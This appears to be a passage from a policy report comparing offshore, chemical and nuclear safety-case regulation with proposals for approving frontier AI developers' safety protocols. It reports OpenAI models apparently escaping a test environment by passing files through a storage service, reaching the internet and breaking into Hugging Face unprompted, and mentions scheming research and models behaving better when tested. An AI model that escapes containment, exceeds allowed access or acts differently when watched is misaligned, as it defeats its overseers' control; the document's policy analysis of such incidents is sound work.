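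The operator pays for the regulator's time. The fee may not exceed the reasonable cost of the work. It covers reading the report, inspections and enforcement, but not prosecutions. The operator cannot choose its assessor, so it cannot look for a lenient one, whereas a developer could under the FRONTIER Act.

Operators must review their reports at least every five years. They must also review them after a major accident, before a change with significant consequences for safety, and when new knowledge, including lessons from accidents and near misses, justifies it. A rule like this would make an AI developer reconsider its filter test as soon as researchers published a serious new way to bypass such filters, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly review.

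The regulator must run a programme of routine inspections without waiting for reports, and must check that each report matches conditions on the site. It must investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible. After an inspection it has four months to tell the operator what to change, and it must return within six months if it found an important breach. The maximum penalty is the same as offshore.

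### Nuclear sites: a licence and a series of permissions

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain. As ONR explains, a licence lasts for the facility's whole life and comes with 36 standard conditions that cover everything from design to decommissioning. Many of the conditions only require the operator to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for activities such as training staff or modifying equipment. The operator writes these arrangements itself, so much of the system works as Braithwaite proposed.

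An applicant must show in a safety case that it can operate the plant safely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also examines the company itself. It expects a licensee to be fully in control of its site and to be an "intelligent customer", which means knowing enough about the work it buys from contractors to judge its quality. An AI regulator might expect the same of a developer that relies on outside testers.

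Once a site has a licence, ONR has six main powers over it: specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. Approval is the closest to what an AI protocol law would need. If ONR approves a company's arrangements, the company cannot change them unless ONR approves the change. Other powers create hold points, stages that the company may not pass without permission. For example, ONR can notify a company that it must not start up a new plant until ONR has consented. The builders of Hinkley Point C in Somerset needed ONR's consent before pouring the concrete base of the first reactor. Many companies have also written extra hold points into their own arrangements, and ONR has a veto at these too.

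ONR does not have to use these powers on every activity, so it can leave routine work to the company and keep its specialists for the steps that matter most. An AI regulator with the same discretion could approve a developer's protocol, let most models go ahead under it, and require consent only for the first model to cross a threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. That would need far fewer staff than licensing every release, but the regulator would have to learn about each model early enough to decide whether to step in.

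Before giving permission, ONR collects advice from inspectors with different specialisms, who assess the company's documents and inspect the site. This can take years. The company behind Hinkley Point C applied for its site licence in July 2011 and received it in November 2012. ONR assesses reactor designs separately, and accepting a design doesn't guarantee a site licence. Its assessment of the Hinkley Point C design ran from 2007 to December 2012. AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

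Companies sort proposed modifications by their importance to safety, and the most important need ONR's agreement. Companies also carry out a full safety review of each plant, usually every ten years. A company needs a new licence to install a type of nuclear plant that its existing licence does not cover. ONR's inspectors check compliance with each condition using a written guide, such as the one for condition 26, which covers how a company controls and supervises its operations. Breaking a condition is a crime, according to the legal publisher Lexis+. The industry pays for most of ONR's work.

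### What the regulator answers for after saying yes

| | Offshore | COMAH | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a favourable decision means | The operator has shown what the law requires it to show | The regulator has examined the report and found no reason to prohibit operation | The company may pass one hold point |
| What the regulator must do next | Judge material changes and enforce the accepted case | Inspect regularly, investigate near misses and make sure the operator acts on its findings | Enforce the licence and decide each later request for permission |
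| How it can change its mind | Require revisions, suspend the case or prohibit operation | Prohibit operation | Change or withdraw the permission, or order the company to stop |

In all three industries, the company remains responsible for safety. An offshore operator with an accepted case must still revise it when circumstances change, and must act if its work significantly raises the risk of a major accident. A chemical company must take "all measures necessary" to prevent accidents, whatever the regulator concluded about its report. The defences to a criminal charge listed in the offshore regulations do not include acceptance by the regulator. If Parliament followed this pattern for AI, a developer could not defend itself on the grounds alone that officials had approved its week-long test. Under Ball's plan, a certificate would usually give it that protection.

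Both the offshore and the COMAH regulations state that a regulator commits no offence by failing in its duties. The COMAH regulator has the most detailed duties after its decision, although it never formally accepts anything. It must go back to inspect the site and check that the operator has made the changes. An offshore or nuclear regulator has put its name to a decision, so it will have more to explain if the decision turns out badly, but the consequences are political. After Piper Alpha, for example, the Department of Energy lost responsibility for offshore safety.

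## Whether regulator acceptance has made industries safer, and whether AI safety cases could support it

British offshore installations have all needed an accepted safety case since November 1995, and no accident on one since then has come close to the scale of Piper Alpha. This is reassuring but proves little, because Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its size in the history of Britain's offshore industry, and thirty years might have passed without another even if the requirement had no effect. Researchers therefore have to study smaller, more common events or ask companies what they changed.

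### Leaks and predicted deaths offshore

HSE made an early attempt before the regime was fully in force. For *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), officials chose thirteen safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after the operator's planned improvements. They calculated that expected deaths on the thirteen installations would fall by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19, with three old platforms accounting for most of the reduction.

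These were predictions, and they relied on figures from operators that needed HSE's acceptance. Some of the improvements had also not yet been made. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, operators could not finish all the necessary work by the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases based on a programme of improvements.

HSE admitted that the regulations were probably not the only cause. The government had already required emergency valves on pipelines in 1989, and companies had changed their equipment after Piper Alpha without waiting for new rules. Aberdeen University researchers surveyed 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report. But some companies acted early because they knew the regulations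 were coming, so improvements made before 1992 may be partly due to the regime.

The assessors' records are better evidence about acceptance itself. By the end of March 1995 they had raised 13 problems that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept a case, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. Operators had dealt with most of these by then. Some installed new equipment or improved the fire protection on escape routes because an assessor had objected. HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as large, since operators prepared more carefully when they knew officials would question them.

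Of about 1,100 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent said that compulsory acceptance made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than a fifth believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of that confidence rested on a misunderstanding.

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied what happened afterwards using records of oil and gas leaks, which can cause fires and explosions like those on Piper Alpha. British installations had 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major. In their main model, leaks per installation fell by 3.2 per cent a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth. That compounds to a fall of roughly 40 per cent over the sixteen years.

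It is harder to show that the regime caused the fall, because the study has no data from before the regime and no comparison group of platforms outside it. Acheampong and colleagues took a downward trend as the sign that the regulations were working, but better technology would produce the same trend. When they added the oil price to the model, the yearly multiplier rose to 0.992, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. When they also added oil and gas production, it rose to 1.021. The oil price climbed for much of the period and British production fell after 1999, so the model cannot easily separate the effect of time from the effects of price and production.

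Most of the fall in leaks also came later than it should have if acceptance had made platforms much less leaky, though the study would not capture any improvement made before 1995. In another version of the model, which estimates each year separately, leaks changed little between 1995 and 2004, then fell to about 40 per cent below their 1995 level by 2008 and stayed there until 2010. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, but it is so imprecise that it probably reflects a quirk in the data. HSE's large programme of offshore maintenance inspections between 2004 and 2007 seems at least as likely to explain the fall after 2004.

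Norway is another reason for caution. Its offshore safety record also improved greatly after 1980, when a floating hotel capsized and 123 people died. Norwegian operators need official consent at certain stages, but the regulator does not formally accept a safety case.

The trade news site Energy Voice reported that the Aberdeen researchers had found "very little" earlier empirical evidence linking the regime to better safety. Their study makes it more plausible that the British reforms, which included a new regulator, more inspections and a duty on companies to analyse their own hazards, helped as a package. It cannot show how much the package would have achieved if companies had written safety cases without needing HSE to accept them. That comparison matters most for AI because California already requires developers to write protocols. The assessors' 588 objections suggest that acceptance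 added something, but nobody has measured how many lives it saved.

### Three approvals that failed

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated American offshore drilling, approved BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had listed walruses and sea otters among the local wildlife, although neither lives in the Gulf. It had also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers, and BP's well leaked oil for 87 days. It released at most about 60,000 barrels a day, an eighth of what BP had said it could handle, but skimming vessels collected only about 3 per cent of the oil.

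A careful reviewer should have noticed that the spill plan mentioned walruses, but its claim about recovering oil mattered more, and MMS could have tested that claim by making the contractors hold a realistic exercise. A better spill plan would not have prevented the blowout, but four days before the accident MMS had also approved BP's procedure for temporarily closing the well. MMS both collected the government's oil revenue and regulated safety, the same conflict of interest that Lord Cullen had wanted to remove in Britain. Paterson notes in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that the disaster led to calls for the United States to adopt something closer to the British regime. Many people therefore blamed the way MMS had regulated, and still wanted officials to judge companies' plans.

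The explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners that same month, happened mainly because the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, did not follow safety requirements. MSHA had approved the mine's ventilation plan. Its investigators later found that the operator had run a cutting machine with water sprays missing and had let explosive coal dust build up. Managers kept hazards out of the official record book and warned workers underground when inspectors arrived. A court sentenced Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, to a year in prison for conspiring to violate safety standards.

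The plan itself had a known weakness. Methane had burst from the mine's floor in 2003 and 2004, and MSHA's engineers had recommended precautions, but the district office never made them part of the approved plan. MSHA also failed to find out that the company was breaking the plan.

Britain's Ministry of Defence approved the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all fourteen people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which wrote most of it, had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The ministry's project team still accepted it, with support from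 QinetiQ, its independent adviser. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. He believed a careful safety case would have exposed the danger.

The ministry flew the Nimrod and both commissioned and approved its safety case, so the example is weaker evidence against approval by an outside regulator than against safety cases in general.

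These disasters show that a regulator can approve a document without learning much about the danger. If an AI developer claims in its protocol that it can shut down an escaped model, the regulator should therefore ask for a demonstration. We cannot tell from the disasters how often approval fails, because there are no investigations of the explosions that good assessors prevented.

### Leveson's criticism

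Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation that when regulators ask people to show that a system is safe, those people will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The Nimrod safety case fits her description well. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that a system is dangerous, starting while they can still change the design. She also complained that supporters of safety cases had offered little careful evidence that they work. Later research on the offshore industry only partly answers that complaint.

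Her critics reply that she is describing bad safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms what its authors already believe. They say a company should start the case when it starts the design, list everything that could go wrong, and keep revising the case until it retires the system. This is close to what Leveson wants. But the critics' reply is too convenient as a defence of safety cases, because people can always explain a failure afterwards by saying the company did the work badly. A regulator needs to be able to tell a good case from a bad one before anything fails.

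A better reply is that the regulator's assessors also read the case and look for what the company has missed. In the sample HSE analysed, about 40 per cent of the assessors' objections concerned how operators had identified hazards or estimated risks. The assessors could find omissions because they already knew how platforms catch fire. A regulator that understood the danger less well than the company would be much less able to correct the company's bias.

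### How AI developers use safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release, and that they could do so with a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their protocols, and researchers at AISI have published sketches and templates, as Feakins and colleagues report. Pistillo proposes that every protocol commit its developer to writing safety cases at set stages and to strengthening its safeguards if a case proves weak. A regulator could then approve the protocol once and use the safety cases to see how the developer applied it to each model.

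In September 2026, two months after its models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

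Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company decides whether a model may move from research to staff use, and then to public release. Each move requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release. These are hold points like those ONR uses for nuclear sites, except that nobody outside OpenAI has to agree before the model moves on.

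### What offshore acceptance relied on

British assessors could judge an offshore platform because they knew the main ways it might kill people and had records of how often equipment failed. The design also stayed much the same for years, and the law set a level of risk to compare it with. Assessors of frontier AI would have some knowledge of the main dangers and some records of failures, but the designs change quickly and the law offers very little to compare the risk with.

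Developers understand some of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping a novice make a weapon. But OpenAI had not anticipated what its models did in July. The company was testing their hacking ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models communicated by writing files to a service that stored software components. They then got onto the internet through the same service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

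Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safety case that OpenAI wrote in June would probably have contained the same mistake, and an official would probably have missed it. Now that the escape route is known, an assessor can ask every developer about it. Offshore oil regulators learned in the same way, but an attacker or a model, unlike oil, might look for a way around the new precautions.

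Feakins and colleagues add that it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should have to consider. Some researchers count only catastrophes, such as events that kill thousands of people, while others include smaller harms. Without an agreed scope, an assessor cannot say that a developer's list of hazards is incomplete.

There are still few records of failures, though the number is growing. In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause some training, the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. If all developers reported every such event, a regulator could estimate how often containment fails and how quickly people respond. Companies now mostly choose what to disclose, and known cases are far fewer than the thousands of leaks British operators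 have reported.

Laboratory tests produce more data, but their results are hard to apply outside the laboratory. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research used a training method to reduce the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in tests that the researchers designed. Unlike a valve, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

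The comparison with other industries is weakest where it depends on a stable design. An offshore platform may operate for thirty years, and its safety case remains useful because most of the structure stays the same. AI developers replace their best models within months, and the new models may be able to do things the old ones could not. OpenAI gives this as its main reason for doubting that AI safety cases can match those in other industries. Safety protocols can also become outdated quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI had decided to rewrite its own protocol, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

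Frontier AI also has no measurable limit on risk like HSE's ceiling on a worker's yearly chance of dying, and the ALARP test does not solve this problem. Feakins and colleagues say that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. They think ALARP makes this easier to handle because the company can stop when further effort would be out of proportion to the improvement. But someone still has to estimate the improvement, and if the harm really is infinite, no amount of effort to reduce the risk can be out of proportion.

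These gaps are smallest for the computer systems around the model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of containment, and has built a central control that should stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A regulator could give the order and time how long the output takes to stop. It could also hire hackers to attack the containment, check that monitoring covers every training run, and repeat these checks when the company changes the system. Shutdown controls and network barriers change too, but engineers can specify how they should perform and test them against that specification. A regulator could start by accepting claims about these systems, without claiming to know whether the model as a whole is acceptably safe.

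### Safety cases or risk reports

Feakins and colleagues support AI safety cases but think most existing work uses the name while omitting much of the method. Developers and researchers tend to write the argument when a model is nearly ready for release and base it on tests that found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. An equivalent safety case for AI would cover development choices, such as which data to leave out of training, and work on it would continue after release.

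They illustrate this with a sketch of an argument that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers only two dangers: that the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer has to give evidence about what it did during development, at release and afterwards. This would give an assessor more places to look for a mistake, but the assessor would still not know how much evidence is enough.

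The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection, which is that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is Leveson's complaint applied to AI. One alternative is a risk report, in which the company gives the evidence on both sides and its best estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is alarming. If no developer can honestly show that its most capable model is safe, a law requiring developers to argue that their models are safe will encourage dishonest arguments.

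Haddon-Cave similarly suggested after the Nimrod disaster that the military call its documents "risk cases" so that authors would think about danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They believe that Greenblatt is criticising safety cases as AI researchers have practised them, and that a proper case would include the evidence he wants.

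A company that submits a safety case must persuade the regulator that the risk is acceptable, and the regulator can refuse approval if the argument is flawed. If the company submits a risk report instead, it only has to describe the risk candidly, and the regulator must decide whether that risk is too high. Developers are less likely to be candid when a bad answer could delay a release. A developer that expects officials to block any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe has a strong reason to report 1 in 2,000. Risk reports therefore seem more useful where no one has to approve them, or where a separate evaluator can publish its own estimate. A regulator with approval powers could combine the two approaches by requiring every safety case to include the best evidence against its conclusion.

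### Testing a claim that a model cannot help

A developer might want to release a model without a special filter because it believes the model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a particular biological weapon. Researchers call this an inability argument. If correct, it is a very strong argument, because an attacker gains nothing by getting past safeguards or stealing the weights.

The developer offers three kinds of evidence. The model does badly on written questions about the relevant laboratory work. Experts spent a month trying to get useful instructions from it and failed. Twenty novices attempted, with the model's help, a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and none succeeded.

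All twenty novices in the trial failed, but this result cannot confidently rule out a success rate of up to 14 per cent with the model's help. If the true rate were 14 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all twenty would fail, because 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. Lowering that ceiling to 1 per cent with the same confidence would take a trial of about 300 novices, all of whom failed. A regulator could easily do this arithmetic and ask for a larger trial.

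| Evidence | What a regulator could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Whether the developer tested the version it plans to release, and whether officials get the same answers | Whether the model was hiding what it knew |
| Expert attempts | The experts' qualifications, their records and the time they spent | Whether more skilful people would have succeeded |
| Novice trial | How the developer chose the novices, what they did and what the numbers can support | Whether failing at the harmless task means failing at the real one |

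Most of these checks require access to staff, records and the model itself, which a company might not give voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Even with complete access, the regulator would need a reason to believe that the tests support the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. For the biological weapon, the developer might argue that nobody can make it without completing a certain step, that novices cannot complete the step alone, and that the model cannot help them with it. An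 outside biologist could challenge each part of that argument. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies list such necessary skills, which he calls precursory capabilities, so that developers would test for the same ones.

The regulator might reasonably accept the claim for this version of the model, with the tools the developer tested, until someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. It would have to reassess the claim if the developer connected the model to specialist software or trained it further on biology. If the developer published the weights, other people could do both, and the regulator could not withdraw its acceptance.

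OpenAI can no longer make this kind of argument for Astra in cybersecurity, where the model has met the company's Critical threshold, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards. A regulator judging that case would have to estimate both what the model can do and what attackers will try next.

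## Who could do the approving: AI safety institutes or a separate regulator

British assessors could challenge an oil company's safety case because they knew how platforms fail. The officials who know most about how frontier models fail probably work at AISI in London and CAISI in Washington, but neither institute has the power to order a developer to do anything. A government that wanted to approve safety protocols could give its institute that power, create a separate regulator for the institute to advise, or have the institute set standards for private verifiers.

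### What the two institutes do now

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, and it remains part of the science and technology department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and has recruited strong technical staff although companies pay more. AISI also wrote Inspect, free software for testing models, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

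In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute put the government's allocation to AISI at £400 million until the end of the decade, or roughly £60 million a year. The government had given existing regulators £10 million to improve their work on AI. The think tank wanted AISI to publish more about its funding and spending.

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so if it finds a weak filter, it can only warn the developer and ministers.

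CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The news aggregator index.vn reported that by May 2026 CAISI was reviewing some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not on that list.

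Both institutes have staff whose job is to attack filters, and who can judge whether a week-long test is realistic. They have less experience judging whether a company's safety staff can challenge its managers, which nuclear inspectors consider when they examine a licensee.

### What Washington asks for before a release

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The formal review scheme is voluntary and comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the most important decision, which is how good at hacking a model must be, on a classified set of tests, to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive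 computer systems. The order only requires officials to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no guaranteed role.

Under the order, a developer that takes part lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer works with officials to choose these partners, who get the model before the public does. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before a public launch.

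In practice the government has gone further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and ordered the company to suspend all foreign access. The action followed a report that users had got past the models' safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

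Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its main inference is reasonable, because a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would be taking a large commercial risk if it refused a request to wait.

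A White House official denied to CNBC in July that the administration approves releases. The same story reported that the government had begun dictating which companies could have early access to new models (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both could be literally true, since choosing a model's first users is different from permitting its release, but the difference may not matter to a developer that cannot sell to most of its customers.

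The legal authority for all this is weak. Congress has never passed a law that expressly lets the executive branch license AI models. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. But it doesn't change agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department could use export controls without relying on the order. For GPT-5.6, the government apparently made a request without using any legal power.

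Outsiders cannot check what standard a model has to meet. When the administration finished designing its hacking tests in August, an official would not immediately explain what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Officials invited the leading developers to read a draft of the framework at a private meeting, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The plan's proposed exemption for lower-cost models with open weights did become public (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

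The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even what it covered was unclear. According to Hashim and colleagues, the informal practice was still going on in early December.

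This practice is closer to model licensing than to approving protocols, and covers less than either would. Officials can clear a model without reading its developer's protocol. Because the order defines covered models by their hacking ability, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and its reported clearance, which suggests that a government review can be quick, though nobody outside the government and OpenAI can tell how thorough this one was.

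### Whether the testers should also enforce

The best reason to have an AI safety institute approve protocols is that a new regulator would need to hire the same scarce people, at the same uncompetitive salaries. An institute also has working relationships with developers and can use classified information. That information could help it decide how long a filter should be tested, which depends on who is likely to attack the filter and how skilled they are. Intelligence agencies may know things about this that they cannot tell the public.

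ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making AISI the licensing authority. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down. A board within the regulator would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would also need a licence, and so would companies that build applications on licensed models. Approval for an application would be automatic if it added no significant capability.

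This would give AISI a lot of work that has little to do with its expertise. A data centre at the proposed limit would need just over three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many sites far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

The Tony Blair Institute wants to keep AISI out of regulation and thinks it would lose its trusted position if it became an enforcer. The institute compares AISI with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, respected technical bodies without regulatory powers. Developers now show AISI unfinished models and discuss the models' weaknesses partly because AISI cannot punish them. They would be more careful about what they told an official who could delay their next release.

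The think tank weakens this argument by also proposing that AISI have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their safety commitments. A developer's lawyers would soon notice that what it told AISI candidly could be used in enforcement against it. To protect candour, a law would have to limit what AISI could pass on, perhaps to test results and serious dangers. The FDA did something similar when it chose not to ask laboratories for their internal inspection findings.

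AISI's lack of regulatory powers has not protected its access to models either. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration explained that the developers were American and the United States should test their models first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic then restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House request may therefore not have been the only reason.

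The administration dropped the request after 17 days. American developers can again give AISI early access without defying their own government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British regulator with a legal right to examine models before their sale in Britain would have had a stronger claim to early access in September. But developers facing conflicting demands would probably have obeyed the American government, which had taken Anthropic's models offline in June, and delayed their launches in Britain.

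An approver would also get some information that AISI doesn't, because a developer that needs a favourable decision has to answer the approver's questions but can ignore AISI's. The approver would probably lose information that people share voluntarily, such as early access to a research model or an engineer's private doubts about a test. AISI's research depends on that kind of help more than approving a protocol does.

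Another objection is that AISI would be judging methods it helped to develop. Many evaluators use its software, Inspect, and its researchers have published templates for safety cases. If a fault in Inspect made dangerous models look harmless, AISI might be slow to notice, and a developer that had used the recommended tool would have a good excuse. This problem is common in regulation and usually manageable. HSE, for example, publishes guidance on chemical safety reports and then assesses reports against it. The problem is more serious if nobody else can check the work.

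The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under the American scheme, the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. The federation proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

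A focus on security could also displace other aims. AISI changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in American policy from making AI systems safe to protecting them and others from attack. Safety and security overlap when the danger is a stolen model or a hacker, but they can conflict over secrecy, because an intelligence agency that learns of a new way to break into computers may want to keep it secret and use it. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 against defining AISI's role only in terms of national security.

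Secret decisions are also easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a company's model to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants such decisions to be disclosed publicly, reviewed by courts and perhaps reversible by Congress. An approver inside a ministry is more exposed to political pressure than one with its own statute. Making AISI an independent body would help, although British ministers once promised to do this for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and never did.

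### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose AISI finds that competent attackers need about ten days to get past a developer's filter, and the protocol requires only a week of testing. If AISI had the power to approve protocols, it could refuse this one the same day. This arrangement is the quickest and needs the fewest people. But the staff who ran the attack would have to judge whether their own result was reliable. They would also decide how much risk the public should accept, and skill at breaking filters doesn't qualify them to do that.

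With a separate regulator, AISI would report how long the attackers took and how confident it was. The regulator would hear the developer's reply and decide whether a week was good enough. This regulator could hold the powers that the Commons business committee wants, including the power to halt a deployment. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that CAISI lead the development of compulsory requirements and that Congress create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. The group also wants to make passing a federal review a condition of government contracts. Even without a licensing law, that would put pressure on developers that sell to the government.

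The regulator would still need some experts of its own. If they could not understand AISI's report well enough to disagree with it, the regulator's approval would only add delay. Nuclear licensees must likewise be an "intelligent customer" for their contractors' work. The regulator might need a few dozen people to play that role for AISI's advice, far fewer than it would need to attack every filter itself.

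The third arrangement keeps government out of most individual decisions. AISI would specify what counts as a credible filter test, and licensed private verifiers would apply the standard to each developer, as they would under the FRONTIER Act or Ball's voluntary certificates. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something similar for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. AISI would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing laboratories, would decide which firms meet them.

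Britain has the beginnings of such a market. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AI assurance accounts for 12,500 British jobs. Most of the people in these jobs probably check ordinary business systems, and only a few could judge whether a frontier model might help make a weapon. Private verifiers would therefore compete with AISI for the same specialists. AISI would also have to recheck some of their work, because developers can look for a lenient verifier.

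A separate regulator is best suited to approving protocols. AISI can report how long attackers need, while a body that publishes its reasons and answers to Parliament decides how much risk is acceptable. The drawbacks are a second organisation and slower decisions, but these matter less when approving a protocol than they would when approving every new model.

### How many assessors it would take

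Nobody has approved a frontier developer's protocol, so any estimate of how much work approval would take has to use figures from elsewhere. A low estimate of the number of developers is five, the number that had agreements with CAISI, and a high estimate is twelve, the number whose protocols METR compared.

SB 53 requires each developer to review its protocol annually, so a developer that changed something at every review would revise its protocol at least once a year. The average American coal mine submits about 3.5 revisions of its ventilation plan a year, which can serve as a high estimate for developers. OpenAI falls between the two, since it published a new framework in May 2026 and decided in August to rewrite its older one.

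Releases are more frequent. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June, and had Mythos 5.1 ready by late September. That is roughly four to six releases a year, counting models launched together as one. Smaller developers may release models less often.

The low figure for the time each review takes is the 30 days that Braithwaite reported for an innovative coal mine plan, and the high figure is the roughly 145 days that British officials spent on one refinery's safety report. These figures exclude testing, which would take about 210 working days in total per model if ten people tested it for the whole 30-day period in Trump's order. The table assumes that each assessor has 200 days a year for this work, after leave, training and meetings.

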